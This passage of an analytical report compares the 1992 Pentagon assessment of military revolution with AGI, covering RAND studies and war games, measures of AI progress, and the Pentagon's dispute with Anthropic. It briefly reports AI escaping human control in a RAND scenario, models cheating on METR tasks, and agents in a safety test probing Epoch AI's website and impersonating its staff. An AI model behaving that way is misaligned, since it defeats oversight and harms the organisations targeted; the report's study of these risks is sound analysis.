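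The second reason is much stronger, because no amount of computing will recover the difference between a real launcher and a decoy if no sensor has recorded it. The first is weaker because a finder rarely needs an exact answer. Finding the best possible delivery route is also NP-hard, but companies plan routes every day because a good route is enough. The hider's own planning problem may also be just as difficult.

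The search for Scuds in 1991 fits RAND's view better than Krepinevich's. The war in Ukraine fits RAND's view only in part. Small groups could hide there but large ones could not gather for an attack, so deception may allow an army to survive but not to advance.

RAND's findings on numbers and on hiding also conflict somewhat. The square law assumes that both sides can see what they are shooting at. Lanchester had another equation for forces that fire into an area without seeing their targets, in which strength is quality multiplied by number rather than by number squared. That equation gives the 300 fighters a strength of 2,700 and the 950 drones only 950, so the drones lose badly. If fog-of-war machines work well, a large fleet may be less useful for shooting than the square law suggests, though cheap drones would make excellent decoys. Dividing war into building blocks makes this kind of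 interaction easy to miss.

### Command and cyber defense

The RAND team thinks that "mission command", in which senior leaders set the goal and local units decide how to reach it, will survive the arrival of AI. It does not expect a single machine general, or swarms that decide everything for themselves. Its reason is that headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not, and AI can make both cleverer without giving either the other's information.

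This depends on how well a headquarters and its units can communicate. A headquarters with perfect links could see nearly everything its units see, and would have less reason to leave decisions to them. RAND's conclusion looks sound against an enemy who jams those links. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that AGI could make war move faster than humans can think, so it would be decisive for commanders to state their intent clearly beforehand.

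The RAND team is more optimistic about defense in cyber war than many specialists. Today a defender has to protect millions of lines of code, while an attacker needs to find only one flaw. If AI writes software with far fewer flaws, the defender gains more than the attacker. But the AI systems guarding a network also become targets, and an enemy who takes over one may gain access to everything it protects.

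*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review that also drew on consultations with prominent researchers, finds that scholars seem to lean toward the view that AI favors the offense but have no consensus. Timing may explain some of the disagreement, because attackers could benefit before defenders do. AI can search old software for flaws immediately, but armed forces will take years to replace the code in weapons they already own.

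Burdette and colleagues advise the American military to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience", whereas ONA avoided making recommendations in 1992. They also think exploiting AI will be as much an organizational problem as a technological one, and here they agree entirely with Krepinevich.

### Five problems and a dispute over decisive advantage

The four competitions cover only part of what RAND's analysts worry about. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. The five problems are:

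1. A country might use AGI to build a "wonder weapon" that gives it a sudden and decisive advantage.
2. AGI might shift military and economic power between countries more broadly.
3. It might help people without expert training to make weapons of mass destruction.
4. AI systems might act on their own, outside human control.
5. The race toward AGI, or its arrival, might make war more likely.

The four competitions and nearly everything in the 1992 assessment belong to the second problem. Krepinevich also worried about instability, but he had no reason to consider a weapon with aims of its own.

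Specialists disagree most about the first problem. In September 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five papers. Among the contributors, the political scientist James Fearon most directly disputes that AGI would be decisive.

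Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that had lost the race to AGI. An attacker would have to destroy practically every weapon the country could use to retaliate, in an operation that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The defender could respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from any network, and other ways to deliver its warheads. Even with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten missile submarines, an attacker would have about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one. Fearon is more worried that AGI would let individuals and small groups build terrible weapons or turn societies against themselves.

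Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, is more alarmed by the race itself. He expects that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks, and he thinks competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety. He also warns that a government might strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller of RAND makes the same point about the danger of such a belief. Neither contradicts Fearon, because leaders could start a war for fear of a first strike that would never have worked.

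Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, while governments are guessing about each other's progress. She suggests that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Her argument depends more on openness than on speed, but openness is less likely, because countries that race rarely share their results. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think ordinary arms control would fail because military and civilian AI are so hard to tell apart. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to be recognizably different from civilian ones.

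The editors let each contributor define AGI, so part of their disagreement may be over definitions. "Decisive" is also ambiguous. Fearon's argument covers the invasion of a nuclear-armed rival, and he reaches his conclusion even assuming AGI gives the attacker massive economic and conventional military advantages. Those advantages could still decide a war over a third country or against a country without nuclear weapons, so a defense secretary would need to know which war the analysts meant.

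### The Two Moonshots game

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations in which players face a crisis caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players advised the US president in a meeting led by someone acting as the national security adviser.

In the first turn, they learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company reported that its model had passed the company's threshold for AGI, and asked for direct government support.

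The players had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were credible, and they wanted the government to get better at judging such claims. Many favored more investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and some discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. The players disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted the government to act aggressively and bypass its normal procedures to move quickly. Players more worried about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

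The game clearly showed which belief mattered most, but it could not test whether that belief was correct because the scenario never established what AGI could do and the players supplied their own assumptions. China's moves were also scripted, so the game did not reveal how a Chinese team would have responded to an American acceleration.

RAND has published after-action reports on other scenarios under the same title. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one scenario four times, with players acting as senior national security officials who faced a cyberattack by AI that had escaped control. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises with 119 participants about AI that helps people make dangerous viruses. They drew up playbooks for such a crisis and a list of things the government would need, including better biological early warning. Most of these practical results would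 be useful even if AGI never arrived.

### An article in PLA Daily

Soviet military writings were among the best evidence ONA had in 1992. A possible Chinese equivalent appeared on January 21, 2025, when PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, gave a full page to an article on AGI and war. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University wrote it. Hu was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large computer war-gaming system.

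Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons, mainly because it would also speed up science. They expect it to disrupt ideas about war far more than mechanization did, and more than information technology, the subject of the 1992 assessment. They also fear that it would favor the attacker and tempt each side to strike first, as Krepinevich feared information networks would. But they doubt that AGI could remove uncertainty from war or change its basic nature, and they want people to keep control of it.

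This is one article, on a page meant for debate, and it consists largely of questions. The Soviet evidence came from many officers writing over more than a decade. Chinese military writing on AI has since concentrated on practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Chinese government's AI plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people should use AI and contained little to suggest a race to AGI. Most Western specialists doubt that AGI is a priority for Beijing, although DeepSeek's founder has said it is his company's goal. CNAS (2026) uses four ways of reading the evidence to judge whether, and how far, China is pursuing AGI, which suggests that the evidence doesn't give a clear answer.

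Rong and Hu also drew on Western sources, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and research in which language models launched nuclear attacks in simulated crises. Their alarm therefore partly reflects the American debate, and American officials would be wrong to treat it as wholly independent. Soviet alarm in the 1980s similarly reflected, in part, what the Pentagon wanted Moscow to fear. Still, the article shows that people near the top of Chinese military education were thinking seriously about AGI by early 2025.

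### Nuclear weapons, electricity and the RMA

Analysts who lack evidence about AGI often reason from older technologies, and the analogy they choose strongly affects their advice. People who compare AGI to nuclear weapons tend to expect it to arrive at a definite moment and make its owner far stronger than everyone else. That expectation makes a race, or a strike to prevent one, seem reasonable.

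Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Schneider that a preventive strike would have to assume that AGI is a definite threshold that brings a sudden jump in capability, that reaching it second is worth almost nothing, and that the attacker knows what to hit and when. Horowitz doubts all of these assumptions. The first already looks weak, since AI companies have passed one threshold after another without agreeing on which of them counts as AGI.

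The nuclear analogy can also support caution. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, borrow a term from nuclear planning, in which a force "rides out" an enemy's first strike and remains able to respond. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, prepare to counter enemy AI, and put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that no conventional military framework can contain AGI and that treating it like nuclear weapons is a mistake. He is right that the comparison fails in an important way, because a warhead cannot improve its own design or pursue a goal.

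The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe prefer to compare AI to electricity. Their paper "Engines of Power" classifies AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy. They argue that such technologies affect armed forces broadly and after a delay, and that much of the effect comes indirectly, through a more productive economy. In their view, the countries that gain most have strong industries and many skilled people in the technology, whether or not they made the first breakthrough. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* makes the compatible point that winning the AI race guarantees no benefit without a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI would lead to an outcome worth having.

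Electricity is the better analogy for AI as armies have used it so far, in guidance, intelligence and planning. It may be a poor guide to timing, because AGI could find many of its own uses, while engineers had to think of every use for electricity.

The RMA is a narrower comparison than electricity because it concerned particular tools for finding and hitting targets. But it draws attention to how armed forces combine new equipment with new methods, which neither the electricity nor the nuclear comparison does well. It also includes documented failures, such as the Army's Future Combat Systems. A defense office could reasonably use electricity to think about national power, the RMA to think about armed forces, and the nuclear comparison to think about what AGI might do to nuclear deterrence.

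### Whether AGI fits the 1992 definition

AGI could contribute to all four elements of a military-technical revolution, including the operational concepts and the reorganization, which people had to supply in every case Krepinevich studied.

Armed forces have begun to try using AI for planning. Richards and Arrington's *The Machine Staff* (2026) describes how an AI system was used at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 to build courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for its commander. Such a plan covers one problem, while an operational concept such as blitzkrieg covers a whole way of fighting, but by most definitions AGI could develop both. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* considers how AI might change military organization, and proposes replacing today's large staffs, which follow a model from Napoleon's time, with smaller ones built around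 AI.

The 1992 definition doesn't require a human to think of the new concept, so AGI can fit it. But AGI would weaken the lesson Krepinevich drew from history, that better concepts separate winners from losers. If several countries can get good concepts from similar AI systems, the concepts will spread quickly too.

The advantage would then go to whoever was willing to act on them. The Navy, for example, cancelled the Arsenal Ship even though its top admiral had supported the ship. An AI staff could have written him a more persuasive plan, but it could not have changed the interests of the carrier shipyards or the officers who opposed him. The fourth element, organizational change, would probably remain the hardest.

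AGI does not fit the definition in two respects. It might speed up research in many fields at once, and so cause several military revolutions instead of being one. Horowitz mentions better batteries for directed-energy weapons and new sensors for finding submarines, either of which could change war in its own way. The definition also assumes that armed forces control what they build. An AI system that pursued its own aims would be closer to another participant in the war than to a weapon, and the 1992 assessment has no category for such a system.

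### From games to tests

The American navy between the world wars shows how war games can lead to knowledge. In the early 1920s, games at the Naval War College suggested that aircraft were most effective when a carrier launched them in large groups. Captain Joseph Reeves, who had studied and taught there, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925 and tested the idea on the *Langley*, the first American carrier. He raised the number of planes on board from about 14 to more than 40 and trained the crews to launch and land them much faster. The Navy knew that the hypothesis from the games was right only after these tests at sea.

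Games about AGI have also produced hypotheses. One is that officials would be unable to judge a company's announcement in time. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal of these games as preparedness, not prediction. That is the right standard for judging them, and it is a mistake to treat agreement among them as evidence that AGI is near or would be decisive.

Much of that agreement comes from how the exercises are set up. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* accepts AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as "a technically credible possibility", because assuming otherwise would leave the country unprepared if it arrived. That is a good reason to plan for AGI, but it isn't evidence of whether or when AGI will come. A Canadian workshop, reported in *AI National Security Scenarios*, concluded that governments must prepare for a range of futures, including AGI within five years. People who accept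 an invitation to discuss such futures are likely to take them seriously, just as the experts on ONA's panels took the revolution seriously after Desert Storm. Donors to RAND's AGI work include several foundations and individuals known for their concern about AI's dangers. RAND states that the donors have no influence on its findings, but they do affect which questions it studies.

Mathematical models have the same limit. RAND has also used game theory to study the race, and found that countries will have reasons to speed up until they can coordinate. The analysts assumed that each country weighs the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks. Their result explains how countries with those perceptions would behave, and it would be the same even if being first brought no real benefit.

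Some of the claims in the four-competitions report are easier to check. In an exercise, an army could have one AI system hide a battalion among decoys and another try to find it, then repeat the exercise with fewer decoys or better sensors. It could also cut the links between a headquarters and its units to see how much mission command helps. Biddle used the same approach with 73 Easting. The results would apply to the AI systems in the exercise, but a much more capable system might be better at hiding, finding or both.

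No exercise could confirm that AGI would make a disarming nuclear strike possible, because the attacker would learn whether the strike worked only by carrying it out.

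## How fast AI moves compared with the time an assessment takes

An army that wanted to test one AI system against another would need months to plan the exercise, run it and write up the results, and better systems would probably be on sale by then. In 1992, ONA could spend most of a year on a study and expect the technology to be much the same at the end.

### Eleven months in 1992 and in 2026

Krepinevich spent about 11 months on the 1992 assessment and thought the revolution could run for one or two more decades. Eleven months is about 5 to 9 percent of that time, so officials still had nearly all of it ahead of them when they read the study.

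AI would have changed far more in that time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it falls about 10-fold in 11 months (13^(11/12)). If an analyst decided at the start of such a study that some use of AI was ten times too expensive for an army, that judgment would be wrong by the time the study was published.

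It is uncertain how fast the cost of running language models is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold a year on two sets of mathematics problems, and of 10-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance. The table shows how far costs would fall at three of these rates during studies of different lengths. The longest, 23 months, is the time ONA took to finish both of its assessments of the revolution.

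| Length of the study | At 3.23-fold a year | At 13-fold a year | At 24.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 11 months | 2.9-fold | 10-fold | 19-fold |
| 23 months | 9.5-fold | 140-fold | 460-fold |

This compares a trend in prices with a transition in warfare, which are different things. If prices fell 13-fold every year for twenty years, the total fall would be a factor with 23 digits, and nobody expects armies to improve by anything like that. The calculation still helps mark out the range of possibilities. An 11-month study will describe an outdated technology if the military value of AI rises as fast as its price falls, but the delay may be as harmless as it was in 1992 if that value depends on how fast armed forces buy equipment and retrain.

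### Other measures of the pace

Mathematics offers the clearest example of rapid progress. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, 14 months later, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and that Epoch considered the test used up. Unlike most of a commander's decisions, however, these problems have answers that somebody can check. The test also cannot measure how fast models improve once they have nearly mastered it.

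METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, a measure with no upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time in METR's original chart at four months. At that pace the horizon would grow almost sevenfold in 11 months.

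A model with a two-hour horizon may be unable to do some of the work a professional does in two hours, because METR's testers resemble new hires who don't know the project, and its tasks are tidier than most jobs. The same proportional gain in horizon can also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

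The models also became too capable for METR's tasks, which METR warned in May 2026 could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, it added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Models did worse on the judgment tasks. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

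Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more damaging comparison, using figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on METR's chart gave task lengths 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The estimates convert a general capability score into hours, which is unreliable, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. A 33-fold gap is also only about 20 months of progress if task lengths double every four months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026, so he disputes the pace as well as the level.

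Pretraining loss, which can be measured without giving a model tasks, is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, before it is trained to solve problems and follow instructions. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. At the new rate, loss would fall as much in 11 months as it did in six and a half years at the old one.

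Several people doubt that this shows AI speeding up its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Ord is probably wrong but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

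Loss also misses much of what has made models better. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss although they came out almost three years apart. Much of the progress in between came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices problems and the training rewards successful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that there is now an opposite mismatch, in which loss breaks from its trend but two broader capability indices do not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

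In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. That increase took about half as long as Krepinevich's study. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the share of work Claude leads does not measure the work's quality or how much sooner it gets done.

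METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, suggests instead that Anthropic may have got a one-time benefit from reasoning models, as OpenAI did a year earlier, when it introduced them in 2024 and its progress doubled in speed. Under either explanation, progress is very fast by the standards of 1992. The explanations differ on whether it will keep getting faster, which would leave next year's assessor even less time.

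### Why armies may change slowly anyway

The main objection to comparing AI's pace with ONA's is that none of these measures counts anything an army has in service. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. Methods can improve every month, but a hospital that wants to use them still has to find a suitable task, test the product, train its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

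Their historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had put small motors on individual machines, rearranged the factory floor and reorganized the work. Better motors alone would not have sped this up much.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, but their argument applies to armed forces at least as well as to factories. The radar work that began with Assault Breaker, for example, took 13 years to reach a battlefield. Even with cheaper AI models, a country still has to build missile factories and give its brigades time to train, and its officers cannot write sound doctrine for equipment they have never used.

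Evidence from ordinary office work supports the same conclusion. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial in which six models, including the top two on its capability index, attempted some of Epoch's real work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks in METR's update.

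If a new use of AI needs ten years to reach most combat units, an 11-month study takes 9 percent of that time, as in 1992. Some of the prices in the study would be out of date when it was published, but its account of procurement, training and doctrine would still be sound. War can shorten this time considerably, as it did for small drones in Ukraine, so an office should not assume the wait will always be ten years.

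### Work that needs little new hardware

The objection is much weaker for military work already done on computers. Someone planning a cyberattack can switch to a better model the day a company releases it. In October 2026, AI agents taking part in another organization's safety test probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents got no private data, but their attempt didn't depend on a procurement program.

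Slow procurement makes this problem worse, because an attacker can improve with each model release while the defender can improve only as fast as the Pentagon's budget process allows. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is entirely right about the defender, the defender is no safer, because the attacker does not have to wait for the defender's organization to change.

Intelligence analysis falls in between. Upgrading the model in a system such as Maven is mainly a software change, but officers still have to approve the model for secret networks, learn where it fails and check what it produces. Checking may take longer as the system proposes more targets.

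AI research needs a great deal of hardware, in the form of chips in data centers rather than new weapons. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, and that researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. By her rough estimate, AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, though METR (2026) has urged caution about earlier self-reports of this kind. The supply of chips is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is rising about fourfold a year.

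Faster AI research has no military effect until somebody uses the results, so here the reply shows only that new capabilities could be developed faster. The reply is strongest for cyber operations, but the objection still holds for ships, aircraft and brigades. A defense office that used one timetable for all of these would badly misjudge some of them.

### Overlapping revolutions

Krepinevich foresaw part of this problem. He thought revolutions might stop being separate events and give way to an era of "continuous, overlapping military-technical revolution". Biotechnology, robotics or directed-energy weapons might interrupt the revolution then under way, or replace it more quickly than that revolution replaced the Cold War way of fighting. He thought this would depend on whether capable states chose to compete. He also saw that in such an era military equipment would become obsolete faster,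 and that producing it on time would matter more.

He did not extend this conclusion to assessments, which can also become obsolete. Asking how far the revolution has gone makes sense when there is a single revolution that lasts for decades. If several overlap, cyber operations might be well advanced while ground combat has barely changed, and each answer will need revising at a different time. ONA updated its 1992 study within a year, which was quick for that office but would be slow for AI.

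### A rolling assessment

A faster assessment could combine one long study of what changes slowly, such as procurement and doctrine, with a few indicators that the staff update often. They would reopen the study when an indicator crossed a threshold set in advance. Each of these changes would save time but have drawbacks.

AI companies are already discussing indicators. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed pretraining loss as a measure that all developers could share and use in common safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it. According to Lorica, one of Anthropic's concerns is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies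 to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

A defense office would need several indicators of AI progress. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth measure, from a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. An office that relied only on that measure would have reported no change in the pace of progress.

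Some of the most useful indicators would be military ones. The Pentagon could record how many days pass between a model's release and its approval for secret networks, how many units have trained with it, and how long it takes to repair a known software flaw. These numbers would measure adoption directly, so they would be better evidence than any benchmark of whether Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds for armed forces. The Pentagon could also collect them without asking a company. But indicators sacrifice depth, because nobody can count new operational concepts, and an office that tracks only what it can count will tend to forget them. The office would also lose some independence, because many of the best numbers on AI itself would come from the companies it was assessing.

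The time evaluations take limits how often an office can update its assessment. METR's evaluation of one model involves about 1,000 runs. These should take a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because tasks break and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR has also had to leave some prominent models unmeasured. Updating every three months looks realistic. At Epoch's rate, costs would roughly halve between updates, a large change but one readers can allow for. ONA's staff used to write about 15 papers a year, so four short updates would not overwhelm them.

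Short cycles leave little time for the historical research and expert panels behind the 1992 assessment. They also make analysts more likely to report noise as change. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated its own speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that about six weeks later METR estimated it at roughly 2 times. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 covers both figures, so the difference may not reflect a real increase. Bracken warned that people who follow the news miss gradual change, and an office that publishes every few weeks could become one more source of news. Working quickly can also make an assessor more dependent on the organization it assesses. METR needed only a few months because Anthropic gave it unusual access, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

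Thresholds fixed in advance make it harder for people to change their standards after seeing the results. Anthropic's safety policy contains one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing in the autumn of 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, Anthropic has not crossed it. The definition usefully narrowed the argument to two factual questions, but an office would also have to decide beforehand who judges the evidence.

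A threshold covers only the developments that the people who set it anticipated. An office that had chosen pretraining loss as its measure in 2023 would have seen little reason to act until 2026, and would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. A better threshold for a defense office would compare two sides, as net assessment is supposed to. It might be the point at which attackers using AI can exploit a newly discovered flaw faster than the Pentagon can repair it.

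Thresholds could also draw the office from diagnosis into policymaking. If its findings automatically triggered a purchase or a ban, it would face pressure from people with money at stake. A threshold that only required the office to reopen its study within 30 days would avoid most of that pressure, though the secretary of defense could still ignore the new study.

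## What a defense office can see of AI built by private companies

An office that revised its assessment of AI every few months would need good data, and AI companies hold most of it. The contrast with 1992 is only partial. The American military had paid for much of the technology behind precision strike, which may have made ONA's job easier, but Krepinevich already expected private companies to take the lead.

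### What Krepinevich expected from industry

Krepinevich wrote that the commercial sector would increasingly be the first to develop the technologies that rival armed forces wanted. He gave three reasons: many of those technologies had originated in the commercial sector, the end of the Cold War had weakened international controls on goods with both military and civilian uses, and military research was shrinking relative to commercial research, with no sign of a reversal.

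The first and third reasons apply to AI at least as strongly. Researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 is more than twice DARPA's total annual spending. The second reason does not apply. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet private companies still lead, so the forecast did not depend on weak controls.

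The Pentagon now assumes that private companies lead in AI. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy that describes a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". The strategy predicts that AI will redefine military affairs within a decade, the shorter of the two periods Krepinevich gave for the military-technical revolution.

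Krepinevich made an exception for a few uses. He thought data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture, and battle management would probably remain mainly in the defense sector. Maven now does both. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and control and for combining intelligence. Palantir, which built Maven, is a defense contractor, so the forecast was right in a narrow sense. But Palantir also sells software to ordinary businesses, and the AI model that Maven reportedly ran in early 2026 was a commercial product.

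He also thought that an advantage based on a single technology would be brief, and that the United States would keep its lead through its skill at joining many technologies into networks, with human experts as the "glue". He considered whether the Pentagon should avoid making its systems too easy to use, because rivals with fewer skilled people would struggle with complicated ones.

AGI would weaken this advantage considerably. By definition it could do most of those experts' work, and a rival might buy it, copy it or build its own. AI companies also compete to make their products easy to use, so the Pentagon cannot keep that barrier in place. A rival would find it harder to develop military services that share information and train together, and Krepinevich counted organization and training as part of the same advantage.

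Krepinevich feared that a foreign state could exercise a "technological veto" by withholding parts in a crisis. The United States would then be where Britain was in 1956, when American pressure forced it to abandon its attack on Suez. He asked whether such dependence would push the Pentagon to prepare only for short wars. His warning still applies to advanced AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan. He expected the Pentagon to get priority access from American companies in a crisis, as it did with civilian airliners, but he did not discuss what would happen if a company refused.

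### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest thing to such a refusal came in February 2026, when Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. Its officials said they had no plans to do either, but that the law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without people. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

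On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

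The Pentagon had good reason to dislike a supplier's veto, since commanders don't want to negotiate a contract during a war. But a warning that a product is unreliable for some purpose is useful information, and the maker is usually the first to have it. If a missile company warned that its missile failed in heavy rain, nobody would accuse it of dictating strategy. This argument does not apply to the ban on mass surveillance, which was a judgment about what a government should do.

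The six-month allowance suggests that the Pentagon could not replace Claude quickly. Maven was reportedly still using Claude when the war with Iran began the next day. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026), an analysis of recent defense legislation, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5 gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules in order to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several companies. Buying from several companies would weaken any one company's veto. The Pentagon's general AI service, GenAI.mil, already offers models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. ExecutiveGov reports that it had more than a million users within two months of opening.

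Such disputes also affect what an assessor can learn. A large customer finds out where a product fails and often hears about planned products early. When the Pentagon cuts off one of the leading AI companies, it loses some of that knowledge, and other suppliers may become less open about their products' weaknesses.

### Released models and company reports

A released model is the easiest evidence to use, because analysts can run and repeat their own tests and give American and Chinese models the same tasks. But a company may release a weaker model than it could have built. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Analysts who tested only the public version would underestimate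 what Moonshot could give the Chinese armed forces.

Companies also use unreleased models internally. Outsiders can be unaware of a change for a long time. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster most of a year before the company published the figures in late November. An office that relied on public information would have seen better models appear during the year without knowing that the underlying trend had changed.

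Missing a model that only its maker can use does little harm to a defense office's estimate of today's military balance, because no army has the model yet. It does more harm to a forecast, especially if the company is using the model to develop the next one.

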